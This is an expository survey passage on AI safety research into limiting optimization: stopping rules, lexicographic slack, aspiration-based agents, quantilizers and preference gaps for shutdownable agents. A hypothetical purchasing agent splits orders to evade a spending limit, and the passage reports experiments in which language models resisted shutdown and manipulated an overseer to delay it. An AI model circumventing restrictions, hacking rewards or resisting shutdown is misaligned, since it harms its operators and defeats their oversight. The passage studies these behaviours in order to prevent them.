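Incompetence can delay the problem. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning algorithm DQN explores so poorly that it never leaves the first room, so changing which items earn a reward cannot retarget it to the other rooms. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much more of the game and is probably much easier to retarget. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that algorithms are often impressive because they are easier to retarget.

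### Stopping with a guarantee

None of these selection rules accounts for how wrong the proxy might be. Goodhart's law says that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Optimizing a proxy often improves the true reward at first and then, past some point, makes it worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a way of limiting effort that accounts for the proxy's possible error and is guaranteed to stop before that point.

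Each policy can be represented as a point in space. Its coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each corner is a policy that never randomizes. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the further a policy lies in that direction, the more reward it earns. The angle between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

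Training starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the proxy. If the true reward points less than 90 degrees away from the proxy, both rewards rise. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can't go straight on, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. Each time it reaches another face, the proxy rises less per unit of distance, and the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

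Suppose the designers are sure that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, and let φ be the angle between the proxy and the direction in which the policy is moving. In the worst case, the true reward points away from the movement by φ + θ. It falls if this is more than 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is its magnitude times cos φ, so training should stop when

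gain in proxy reward ÷ distance moved < sin θ × magnitude of the proxy

The magnitude includes only the part of the reward that can distinguish between policies. If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops once the proxy rises at less than half its maximum rate. Unlike a tolerance, this test compares the size of a gain with the change in behaviour needed to get it.

In the purchasing example, the agent has three options: never placing the order, which is worth 0; waiting for approval, which is worth 0.900; and splitting the order, which has a proxy score of 0.903. Suppose for now that splitting does only modest harm and its true value is 0.500. The angle between the proxy and true utilities is then about 26 degrees, so a bound of 30 degrees is correct.

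The agent begins by choosing each option a third of the time, which gives an average true value of 0.47. Training makes it stop neglecting orders, and it reaches a face of the solid when it waits about half the time and splits orders the other half. The average true value is then 0.70. From here, the proxy can rise only if the agent replaces waiting with splitting, and even a large change in behaviour would raise it by at most 0.003. The rate of gain drops to about 0.3% of what it was, and training stops. Without the stopping rule, the agent would continue until it split every order, and the average true value would fall to 0.50.

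So the rule prevents the fall, but the agent still splits half its large orders, because the guarantee covers the true reward and not the restriction. The guarantee also depends on the angle. With the actual hidden cost of 10, the angle is about 115 degrees, and the true average falls from the first step. Designers who still believed the angle was 30 degrees would stop training at the same half-and-half policy, after the true average had fallen from −2.73 to −4.11.

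Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward. Overestimating it only makes training stop sooner than it needs to, but underestimating it can be as bad as having no stopping rule. The designers must also calculate how often a policy takes each action in each situation, which takes a lot of computation in a large environment.

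The experiments used small simulated environments, such as grid mazes and randomly generated decision problems. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases, and the stopping rule prevented all of these falls. But the rule also lost true reward, because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle might fall, even if the true reward would keep rising. The average loss was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. The median loss was about 0.1% in the random problems but more than 40% on a grid beside a cliff.

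### Other ways of knowing when to stop

Later researchers have replaced the angle with quantities that may be easier for designers to estimate. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes only that the proxy and the true reward are correlated over the behaviour of some base policy, such as a model of how humans act. It proves a lower bound on the true reward for an agent that is penalised for straying from that policy.

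A high correlation can conceal a rare but serious harm. Suppose the proxy gives each of the human buyers' orders 1 if it arrives on time and 0 if it is late, and the true utility is the same score minus 10 if the buyer split the order. The buyers split only 1 order in 10,000, so the correlation between the two scores is about 0.95. A designer who saw that figure might think the proxy was nearly perfect. Because the correlation doesn't rule out the harm, the protection has to come from the approach's penalty.

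In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the agent against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. Their method had better worst-case results than the earlier method in five environments. The designer still has to supply the correlation, and the guarantee covers only policies that use only actions the reference policy sometimes takes. The correlation doesn't limit how bad other actions could be, so a workaround that no human has tried falls outside the guarantee.

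Designers could instead watch the true reward as optimization proceeds. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as a model optimizes the proxy harder. A designer who sees the reward begin to fall can therefore return to the peak without missing a higher one later. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate this point in advance and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimization. Both claims can be true, but returning to the peak doesn't help if the first sign of trouble is irreversible harm.

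*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that the true reward may begin to fall while the proxy is still improving, so a designer who waits for the proxy to level off may stop too late. The evidence for when to stop has to come from a separate source that the optimization can't influence. *EvalStop* (2026) tests this idea in simulated training runs for language models, stopping a run when its scores on separate evaluations show that it has gone wrong. Of the runs it flagged, 98% had gone wrong, and it stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs. Two simpler rules, stopping at a fixed point in training and stopping when the training loss levelled off, either stopped far too many healthy runs or caught only about half as many bad ones.

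Auditors could provide the separate evidence for the purchasing agent by examining a sample of large purchases, and they could stop the training if the agent splits purchases more often than human buyers do. But they would have to recognize a split, which can be hard, as the Army's example of the Monday and Wednesday purchases shows.

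## Using the slack for a second criterion, a target range or a preference gap

A tolerance of 0.01 allows the purchasing agent to wait for the manager, but the selection rules above don't make it use that slack to protect the spending limit. Designers can direct how the agent uses the slack by having it satisfy a second criterion, aim for a score below the maximum, or leave some options unranked. Each design keeps the agent from breaking the limit for some gains but not others, and an agent that aims below the maximum may break the limit for a small gain but not for a large one.

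### A second criterion

Suppose the agent keeps every plan that scores within ε of the best and then takes the one that splits the fewest orders. With ε = 0.01, it waits for the manager every time. With ε = 0.001, it discards the compliant plan before applying the second criterion, and it splits the order. The agent respects the limit as long as the gain δ from splitting is no greater than ε.

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, showed how to plan this way when one decision leads to another. A lexicographic ordering works like a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match. Adding slack lets the second objective also decide between options that are nearly equal on the first. The algorithm has three steps:

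1. In each situation, calculate the value of every action for the first objective, assuming that the agent takes the action now and behaves optimally afterwards.
2. Discard every action whose value is more than η (eta) below the best.
3. Choose among the remaining actions to maximize the second objective. If there is a third objective, discard actions again and repeat.

The allowance η has to be smaller than the total slack ε because the agent may lose that much value at every step. With a discount factor of γ, these losses add up to at most η/(1 − γ), so Wray and colleagues set η = (1 − γ)ε.

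If the purchasing agent's γ is 0.99 and its designers allow a total slack of 0.01, it can give up only 0.0001 on each order, so it splits the order instead of waiting for the manager. To let it wait every time, they would have to allow a total slack of 0.3, which is still only a third of 1% of the roughly 90 points it could earn. Wray and colleagues note that their bound covers the worst case and that designers can relax it in practice.

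They tested the algorithm on route planning for a car that can drive itself only on main roads. When the driver is alert, the planner minimizes travel time first, but it may give up 10 seconds to use roads where the car can drive itself. When the driver is tired, it minimizes fatigue first. On a map of central Boston, it chose the direct route for an alert driver and a longer, self-driving route for a tired one.

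Other researchers apply the slack to whole policies. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps every policy whose expected total on the first objective is within a set amount of the best, then narrows the remaining policies in the same way on the next objective. If 1 order in 200 is large, waiting for approval on every large order lowers the agent's average score by only 0.000015, so a slack of 0.001 is enough to keep the policy that does so. A tolerant agent's freedom in rare situations was a danger when nothing determined how the agent would use it, but it helps here because the second criterion determines that.

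A fixed threshold can replace the slack. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each objective except the last has a threshold beyond which further improvement brings no benefit. As with a satisficer, a better workaround then can't rule out the compliant plan.

| How the designers limit the loss | Largest gain at which the agent can still wait |
|---|---|
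| Slack of 0.01 on each order | 0.01 |
| Slack of 0.001 on each order | 0.001 |
| Slack of 0.01 on the discounted total (γ = 0.99) | 0.0001 |
| Slack of 0.001 on the average, with 1 order in 200 large | 0.2 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.893 | Any, if waiting scores at least 0.893 |

Designers could also rank the restriction above the task, so that no gain would justify splitting an order. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives shutdown commands this kind of priority over an agent's other tasks. But Wray and colleagues warn that strict priority can be too rigid, since it forbids accepting even a minimal risk for a large saving. An agent that put avoiding splits first might stop ordering altogether, in case two innocent orders turned out to count as a split.

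A little slack on the safety objective would loosen this. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) describes a route-planning method that first minimizes the worst single cost along the route, keeps the actions that come within a small slack of that minimum, and only then optimizes the next objective.

### Whether the second criterion recognizes a split

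In the cases so far, the agent could recognize a split. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, studied the harder case of an agent that doesn't know in advance which of its actions do damage. In their example, a robot has to push a box across a room quickly. Its designers forgot about the rug, so the robot pushes the box over the rug and dirties it.

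The robot first collects feedback from people or by exploring. It then trains a model to predict the penalty for each action in each situation, and plans again with the task as its first objective and the predicted penalty as its second. A longer version, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), calculates how much slack the robot needs. This is the score of the best plan using all its actions minus the score of the best plan without the actions that cause side effects. For the purchasing agent, the slack is 0.903 − 0.900 = 0.003, which equals the gain δ. If the robot cannot complete its task without side effects, no amount of slack is enough.

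They tested the method in simulations on 15-by-15 grids, where an agent pushed a box or drove past puddles. The slack it needed was typically within 15% of the task's expected cost. The agent tended to do more damage when allowed only 40% of the calculated slack than when allowed all of it. An agent that asked people to approve or reject random actions did much less damage after 500 questions if those people rejected every harmful action. If they rejected only severely harmful ones, it never learned about mild harm. An agent that watched demonstrations learned nothing about situations the demonstrators hadn't entered.

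Learning also suffered when the agent's description of the world left out a relevant detail, such as the type of floor. This is a serious problem for the spending limit. The method attaches each penalty to one action in one situation, and Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that it can't handle harm that arises only from a sequence of actions. Each $4,000 order is harmless by itself. For the agent to learn that the pair is harmful, its description of the situation would have to include what it had already ordered and why.

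Recognizing most splits is not enough either, because when two plans carry the same predicted penalty, the planner picks the one that does better on the task. If its model recognizes only 14 of the agent's 15 ways of splitting an order, the remaining one gets the same predicted penalty as waiting for the manager and scores higher, so the agent uses it every time. A badly chosen criterion could do harm even if it worked perfectly. For example, an agent told to disturb as few employees as possible would split orders to avoid bothering the manager.

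Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that people can also change the agent's surroundings, for instance by removing the rug. This can prevent harm from a sequence of actions without the agent having to learn anything. A company that sped up its approvals until waiting scored 0.904 would remove the reason to split orders, which scores 0.903.

### Aiming for a range

In the post *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed using the room below the maximum for a target range instead. His doubly bounded satisficer acts so that its expected utility falls between a lower bound q and an upper bound r. An ordinary satisficer has only the lower bound.

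With a target range of 0.895 to 0.902, the purchasing agent can wait for the manager, which scores 0.900, but it can't split every order, which scores 0.903. A larger gain usually makes an agent more likely to use a workaround, but this range excludes a workaround that scores 0.920 and allows one that scores 0.901.

Armstrong illustrates the design with an agent that sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and receives whichever it picks. If its target range is a narrow band around 1/2, it can pick at random. If the band is around 2/3, it has to take the higher number nearly every time, as a maximizer would, because 2/3 is the highest possible average. For a target in between, it can take the higher number when both are above 1/2 and otherwise pick at random. Armstrong calculates that this averages 19/48, which can't be right because always picking at random averages 1/2. The correct figure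 is 25/48.

He says the design isn't directly useful. It belongs to a wider class, which the post *Agents that don't become maximisers* describes as agents that maximize some function of their expected utility instead of expected utility itself. For example, the function could peak at an expected utility of 0.900 and fall on either side.

### Passing a target from step to step

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and colleagues have developed this idea into a planning algorithm. They write in their introduction to the project, *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, that they want to avoid utility functions altogether. An aspiration is a set of acceptable results, which can cover several quantities at once. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give the example of buying a total of ten apples and oranges for at most €1 each in *Non-maximizing policies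 that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*.

Such a target is hard to meet over many decisions. At each step, the agent works out which expected totals it can still achieve. It selects a few candidate actions, gives each a target that it could reach after taking that action, and sets the actions' probabilities so that the average of these targets is acceptable. After choosing an action, it gives a target to every situation that might follow. It sets these targets so that, when each is added to what the agent earns on the way, their average, weighted by the chance of each situation, equals the action's target. The agent then repeats the process in the situation that results. Every target is achievable, so the expected total is certain to be acceptable if the agent's model of the world is correct.

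Suppose the purchasing agent has two large orders to place and a target of 1.8 for their combined score. If it waits for approval of the first, it earns 0.900 on average, which leaves a target of 0.900 for the second. If it splits the first, its target for the second drops to 0.897, which it could hit by waiting for approval 99.7% of the time and otherwise never placing the order.

The agent only has to hit the target on average, which is a weakness because it can mix an extreme plan with a useless one. With a target of 0.900 for a single order, the agent could split 99.7% of large orders and never place the remaining 0.3%. The company would suffer an average harm of 9.97 per order, almost as much as from a maximizer. Armstrong's agent can do the same. In general, if doing nothing scores zero, the agent can choose, with a probability of up to 0.900/K, a plan that scores K. This limit keeps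 the agent from using a plan often only if the plan scores far above the target, so it does almost nothing to prevent circumvention for small gains.

The algorithm of Dima and colleagues can produce such mixtures. It chooses one candidate action freely and, if that action would overshoot or undershoot the target, mixes in just enough of a counteracting one. It gives the freely chosen action the highest probability the target allows, so if that action is to split, the agent splits nearly every time.

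The protection has to come from how the agent makes the free choice, and Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for it. The agent could prefer actions that keep the variance of the total low, which would count against many mixtures of extremes. It could avoid situations in which a malfunction would make the future very unpredictable. Or it could stay close to a default policy, such as one learned by watching people. They advise against fully optimizing for any of these criteria, because that could also lead to extreme behaviour, and suggest that the agent choose at random with a bias towards safer actions.

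Using variance as the second criterion doesn't help with the spending limit. Because each order scores either 1 or 0, any plan with a 90% chance of success has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, whether the agent waits for the manager or splits some orders and abandons others. Staying close to human behaviour would help more, since human buyers rarely split orders.

The designers could also put the restriction into the aspiration. Dima and colleagues show that an aspiration can include the probabilities of particular events, so the designers could require at least an 89% chance of on-time delivery and at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a split. The averaging trick fails here because the requirement limits the average rate of splitting. This limit applies whatever the size of the gain, provided that the agent's model recognizes splits.

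Dima and colleagues tested how much computation the method needs, not whether it prevents harm. They ran part of the algorithm in randomly generated environments, and the number of rounds it took to find suitable reference policies appeared to grow in proportion to the number of quantities in the aspiration. The algorithm assumes a finite environment with known probabilities, in which the agent never returns to an earlier situation. Preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggest that an agent could learn the reference policies instead of calculating them, and the post *Aspiration-based Q-learning* presents learning algorithms of this kind.

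### Preference gaps

The agents discussed so far can score every plan and compare any two. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents that cannot always do this. In *The shutdown problem*, he distinguishes two ways to lack a preference.

Someone offered two envelopes, each containing three dollar bills, is indifferent between them. Adding one more dollar to either envelope settles the choice. Someone choosing between careers as an accountant and a clown may also lack a preference, but might still lack one if the clown's salary were slightly higher. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, a lack of preference that is insensitive to at least some "sweetenings", or improvements to one option.

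Exact indifference would barely protect the spending limit, because any gain breaks a tie. A tolerance protects it against gains up to ε. A preference gap can protect it against gains of any size, but no utility function can represent such a gap. Suppose the agent lacks a preference between waiting and splitting, and also between waiting and a slightly better split, yet prefers the better split to the ordinary one. If lacking a preference meant having equal utility, both splits would have the same utility as waiting, so the agent could not prefer one to the other.

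Thornley developed the idea to prevent agents from resisting shutdown. An agent that ranks or ties every pair of options can be indifferent between early shutdown and at most one of several longer runs that it ranks differently. For example, if it is indifferent between stopping now and making $1 later, it can't also be indifferent between stopping now and making $2 later. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reviews his related result that agents will prevent shutdown if they think they can do more good by staying on, and cause it if they think the opposite.

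In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) therefore proposes agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. They never prefer a longer run to a shorter one, however much better the longer run becomes. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the chance of each run length. In an example from his earlier post, the agent can block its shutdown button at a cost of 1.

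| | Leave the button | Block the button |
|---|---|---|
| Score if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Score if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Expected score | 1.2 | 1.8 |

A maximizer blocks the button to gain 0.6. Thornley's agent leaves it alone, because leaving it scores higher whether shutdown comes early or late.

The protection ends as soon as blocking the button raises the score for every run length. If blocking scored 1.001 and 3.001, the agent would do it for a gain of 0.001. Thornley relies on the fact that interfering with shutdown usually uses up resources.

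### A preference gap for the spending limit

Thornley notes that similar conditions could be useful wherever designers want an agent to have preferences within each of several contexts but not between them. For the purchasing agent, the contexts could be orders the manager reviews and orders the manager doesn't review. A review is much easier to observe than a split purchase.

However, Thornley defines lacking a preference between options as choosing between them at random. If submitting the $8,000 order always leads to a review and splitting it never does, the agent is choosing between the two contexts. If it picks each half the time, the average harm is 5 per large order. In other accounts of incomplete preferences, an agent that lacks a preference sticks with the status quo. If the status quo were the company's standard procedure, the agent would always submit the order, whatever the gain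 from splitting it. Thornley objects that some choices have no obvious status quo.

His version can protect the limit if either plan might lead to a review. Suppose the manager reviews 1% of split orders and 99% of large ones. Submitting the large order scores 0.900 with a review and 0.905 without one. Splitting it scores 0.880 with a review, because the manager sends it back, and 0.903 without one. Splitting has the higher average, 0.9028 to 0.9001, so a maximizer splits. An agent with no preference about being reviewed submits the large order, because that scores higher both with a review and without one. If splitting scored even slightly higher in both cases, the agent would split.

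### Training agents to have the gap

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) train this behaviour by putting an agent through the same task many times without letting it remember how long its earlier runs lasted. The agent earns less each time it repeats a run length, so its best policy is to vary the length at random and do as well as it can within each length. They found that simple agents in small grid worlds learned to do both.

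Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to larger learning agents and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each language model on 2,048 prompts that offered a good and a bad option of each length. Before training, Qwen put a 99.5% probability on the long options and Llama put 78.9%. After training, both models put close to 50% on the long options and almost never chose a bad option.

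The researchers then gave the models a kind of choice that wasn't in their training. The models could make a later shutdown more likely, which raised their expected score but lowered their score for every run length. The average probability of doing this fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of prompts on which it was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. In an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to delay its shutdown, and training reduced the rate at which it did so from 91% to 47%.

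These are large reductions, but a model that still gives up score to delay its shutdown in almost a third of cases is far from reliable. In further tests, Qwen roughly followed the pattern that Thornley's theory predicts. It favoured influencing its shutdown when this raised its score for every run length, was close to indifferent when this didn't reduce its score, and weakly avoided it when this lowered both its expected score and its score for every length. Llama was reluctant to influence its shutdown even when this would have raised its score for every length, so it had learned a broader reluctance than the researchers intended.

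## Quantilizers: capping how often any option is chosen

Most of the designs above protect the spending limit only if the agent can recognize a split order, or only against gains of certain sizes. A quantilizer needs neither condition. It can improve on human buyers' choices, but it can't make any particular choice much more often than they do, and they almost never split orders.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of her work, describes the design as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer. The designers supply a base distribution, usually the probability that a human would choose each option, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The agent then follows three steps:

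1. Rank the options by expected utility.
2. Go down the ranking, keeping options until their base probabilities add up to q.
3. Choose one of the kept options at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With q = 0.01, the purchasing agent picks at random from the best 1% of what human buyers would do. With q = 1, it imitates them. As q approaches zero, it tends toward the highest-scoring plan a human buyer might ever choose.

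The agent can work from a sample of plans instead of a complete list. If the company has a model that generates plans as its buyers would, the agent can draw several thousand plans from it and find the score that only 1% exceed. It then draws new plans until one beats that score, which takes about 100 draws on average.

### The cap

A quantilizer never chooses an option more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does:

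P(option) ≤ base(option)/q

The kept options have a total base probability of q, so the agent divides each one's base probability by q to make the total 1. Lower-ranked options get probability zero. If the last kept option straddles the cutoff, only part of its base probability counts, so its final probability is below the cap.

The same limit holds for any group of options. Human buyers split 1 order in 10,000, so all the ways of splitting an order have a combined base probability of 0.0001. With q = 0.01, the agent can split at most 0.0001/0.01 = 1% of its orders. This limit stays at 1% however many ways of dividing $8,000 the software distinguishes, because they all share the same 0.0001.

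The cap also limits harm that nobody has identified. The average harm is the sum of each option's harm multiplied by its probability. Since no probability exceeds 1/q times its base value, and harm is never negative, the sum can't exceed 1/q times the human average. According to MIRI, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that from the base distribution, and the expected harm from a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times as much.

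Taylor proved that no other rule with this guarantee has a higher expected utility. If a rule chose some option more than 1/q times as often as humans do, and all the hidden harm lay in that option, the rule's average harm would exceed 1/q times the human average. So a rule that keeps within the bound wherever the harm lies can't choose any option more than 1/q times as often as humans do. A quantilizer gets the highest expected utility possible under these caps by giving the best option as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

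### Why the size of the gain doesn't matter

A split's score affects only its rank. Once a split is among the kept plans, a higher score doesn't make the agent choose it more often. The table assumes that the worst plan in the top 1% scores 0.885.

| Score of the split | Gain (δ) | Maximizer | Agent with ε = 0.01 | Quantilizer with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.880 | −0.020 | Never splits | Never splits | Never splits |
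| 0.899 | −0.001 | Never splits | May do either | Splits 1% of the time |
| 0.903 | +0.003 | Always splits | May do either | Splits 1% of the time |
| 0.990 | +0.090 | Always splits | Always splits | Splits 1% of the time |

The cap applies even to workarounds nobody has thought of yet. A quantilizer uses a new workaround at most 100 times as often as human buyers would, however high it scores, and never uses one that they would never use.

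However, the quantilizer is no less likely to circumvent the restriction when the gain is small. It splits 1 order in 100 even when splitting scores slightly worse than waiting, whereas a maximizer would always comply in that case.

### What happens as q falls

A lower q raises the average score of the kept plans, but it also loosens the cap. Suppose human plans average 0.60 on the proxy utility, the top 10% average 0.85, the top 1% average 0.89 and the top 0.1% average 0.898, while splits score 0.903, higher than any other plan.

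| q | Average proxy score | Chance of splitting | Average hidden cost | Score minus hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.600 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.599 |
| 0.1 | 0.850 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.840 |
| 0.01 | 0.890 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.790 |
| 0.001 | 0.898 | 10% | 1 | −0.102 |
| 0.0001 | 0.903 | 100% | 10 | −9.097 |
| Maximizer | 0.903 | 100% | 10 | −9.097 |

At q = 0.01 the agent does clearly better than the human buyers, even after the company subtracts the hidden cost. At q = 0.001 it does worse than an agent that never orders anything, which would score zero. At q = 0.0001 the cap allows a probability of 1, so it no longer protects the limit, and the agent behaves like a maximizer.

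If k is the average hidden cost of human decisions, the agent's average can be as high as k/q. Each tenfold cut in q multiplies this limit by ten, while the proxy score can only rise towards 0.903. In this worst case, lowering q slightly improves the result only if the average kept plan scores more than k/q above the worst kept plan. At q = 0.01, that margin is 0.890 − 0.885 = 0.005 and k/q is 0.1, so the company should raise q instead. Of the values in the table, q = 0.1 gives the best result.

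The designers may not notice, because they see only the proxy score, which improves each time they lower q. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, two MIRI researchers, warned that a quantilizer gives its designers a setting that seems to improve performance as they adjust it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly all at once. At q = 0.01, the agent has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 large orders without a split. If the designers saw no splits and lowered q to 0.001, they would probably get their first one within seven orders.

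How soon selection backfires depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated picking the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 random options. As the number of options grew, the true value of the pick kept rising when the proxy's errors followed a bell curve, but it never rose significantly above zero when they followed the Lévy distribution, which produces extreme values very often.

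The designers could also discard the top 0.1% of plans, which currently includes the splits. The agent would then choose from the remaining 0.9%, which average 0.889, and would never split an order as long as the splits stayed in the top 0.1%. If a slower supplier lowered the splits' score to 0.895, some or all of them could fall into the range that the agent keeps, and it would split up to 1.1% of its orders. Taylor's proof makes no assumption about which plans carry the hidden cost, so it gives no reason to discard the best ones.

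### Choosing the base distribution and q

How well the cap prevents harmful actions depends on how rare they are in the base distribution. MIRI gives the example of an AI told to cure cancer that could reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. Few humans would propose this, so a quantilizer based on human proposals is unlikely to do it, even if a flawed utility function ranks it highly.

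Taylor et al. (2016) identify the choice of base distribution as the main problem with quantilizers. A random choice from the whole distribution has to be safe, and a random choice from its top 1% has to be good enough to do the job. Randomly generated order forms, for example, might be harmless, but even the best 1% of them would probably be useless. Human decisions work better for purchasing, but perhaps not for a task that almost no human can do. A designer could lower q until the top fraction contained a solution, but this might loosen the cap so much that it no longer gave any protection.

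A very accurate model of a single buyer might predict one plan with near certainty, which would leave the quantilizer nothing to choose from. The designers could get more variety by drawing on many buyers, or by varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which a buyer reads the suppliers' offers.

The base distribution also has to describe the agent's situation. Suppose the rate of 1 split in 10,000 came from orders of all sizes, and only 1 order in 200 was large enough to need splitting. The buyers would then be splitting 1 large order in 50. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have no effective cap on splitting large orders, because 0.02/0.01 is 2 and a probability can't exceed 1.

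To set q, the designers can divide the human average hidden cost by the average they would accept. If the company accepts 0.1 per order, q is 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. The post *explained simply quantilizers* also suggests adjusting the percentage to the designers' tolerance for risk. But a hidden cost is hard to measure, so it may be easier to start from the rate of splitting. A company that wants its agent to split at most 1% of orders can divide the human rate by 1%, which again gives 0.01.

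The estimate of the human rate has to be reliable, and it takes a lot of data to show that an event is rare. If auditors examined 1,000 large orders and found no splits, the true rate could still plausibly be 3 in 1,000, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then split 30% of its orders. The auditors would need about 30,000 orders without a split to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than 1 in 10,000. The cap also becomes ten times looser if the model of the buyers generates splits ten times as often as real buyers make them.

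A quantilizer can't enforce a restriction that humans often circumvent, such as a ban on sharing passwords. If buyers split 1 order in 100, an agent with q = 0.01 could split every order. The designers then need a better base distribution, for instance one drawn only from buyers whose orders pass an audit.

MIRI also notes that quantilizers do poorly over repeated decisions, where the looseness of the caps can multiply, and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. To illustrate the second weakness, suppose half of all ordinary orders did a hidden harm of 5, perhaps by bankrupting a small supplier, and the other half did a hidden good of 5. Human buyers would break even on average. But if the harmful orders scored slightly higher on the proxy, the quantilizer might choose only those and lose 5 every time. With q = 0.01, the bound allows a harm of up to 250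 per order, which is useless as a guarantee because no order does more than 5.

### Base distributions that favour short programs

LessWrong user itaibn0 argued in 2021 that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a maximizer whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits. With q = 0.01, that is about 6.6 bits, less than a computer normally uses to store one letter. MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and were mostly dissatisfied with the idea, so itaibn0 concluded that quantilizers are a failure too.

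Both halves of the argument hold only up to a small constant number of extra bits. To show that the limited maximizer does at least as well as the quantilizer, itaibn0 imagines a numbered list of random draws from the base distribution. A list a few times longer than 1/q almost certainly contains an option from the top fraction q. The maximizer can name that option by its number, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits.

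This half works for any base distribution, but it does not weaken the cap. A list of 100 plans drawn from human buyers has only about a 1% chance of containing a split. A maximizer that has to choose from a fresh list of this kind for each order therefore splits at most about 1% of the time, as the quantilizer does.

The other half is meant to show that the quantilizer does at least as well as the limited maximizer. It assumes that every strategy with an n-bit description makes up roughly 1 in 2ⁿ of the base distribution. This is true if the base distribution consists of randomly generated computer programs, because short programs then come up far more often than long ones. A harmful strategy with a 10-bit description would account for about 1 program in 1,000, so a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could choose it most of the time.

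How often human buyers choose a plan doesn't depend on the length of its description. "Split the order" is a very short instruction, but they split an order in only one of every 10,000 decisions. Suppose the company's software has 64 standard commands, so that each takes 6 bits to specify, and one of them splits an order. A maximizer that may send any one command splits every large order, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and a human base distribution splits 1% of them. The equivalence therefore fails in the case Taylor had in mind.

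A quantilizer with q = 0.01 typically does about as well as the best of 100 human attempts. That may be enough for purchasing, but not for tasks that need plans far beyond what humans could produce.

### Choosing among states with high rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applied quantilization to agents that see the wrong reward in some situations. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward, so an ordinary learning agent would stay there.

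Their quantilizer first visits every state, meaning every situation the agent can be in, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold and stays there. If only a few of the high-reward states are corrupt, the agent will probably pick one where the reward is real.

Let κ (kappa) be the largest share of states that could be corrupt, and t the threshold, with rewards between 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are common, so that at least a share 1 − t of the states reach the threshold. At worst, corrupt states make up κ/(1 − t) of these and are truly worth nothing, while the others are worth exactly t. The average true reward is then at least

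t × (1 − κ/(1 − t))

A higher threshold makes the genuine states better but increases the share of corrupt ones. The best compromise is t = 1 − √κ, which guarantees a reward of (1 − √κ)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. Under the same assumptions, a standard agent can lose nearly all of the reward.

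This agent weights all states equally instead of by human behaviour, so if it chose among 15 splits and 5 compliant plans, it would still split 75% of the time. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method's safety depends on the number of corrupt solutions relative to good ones.

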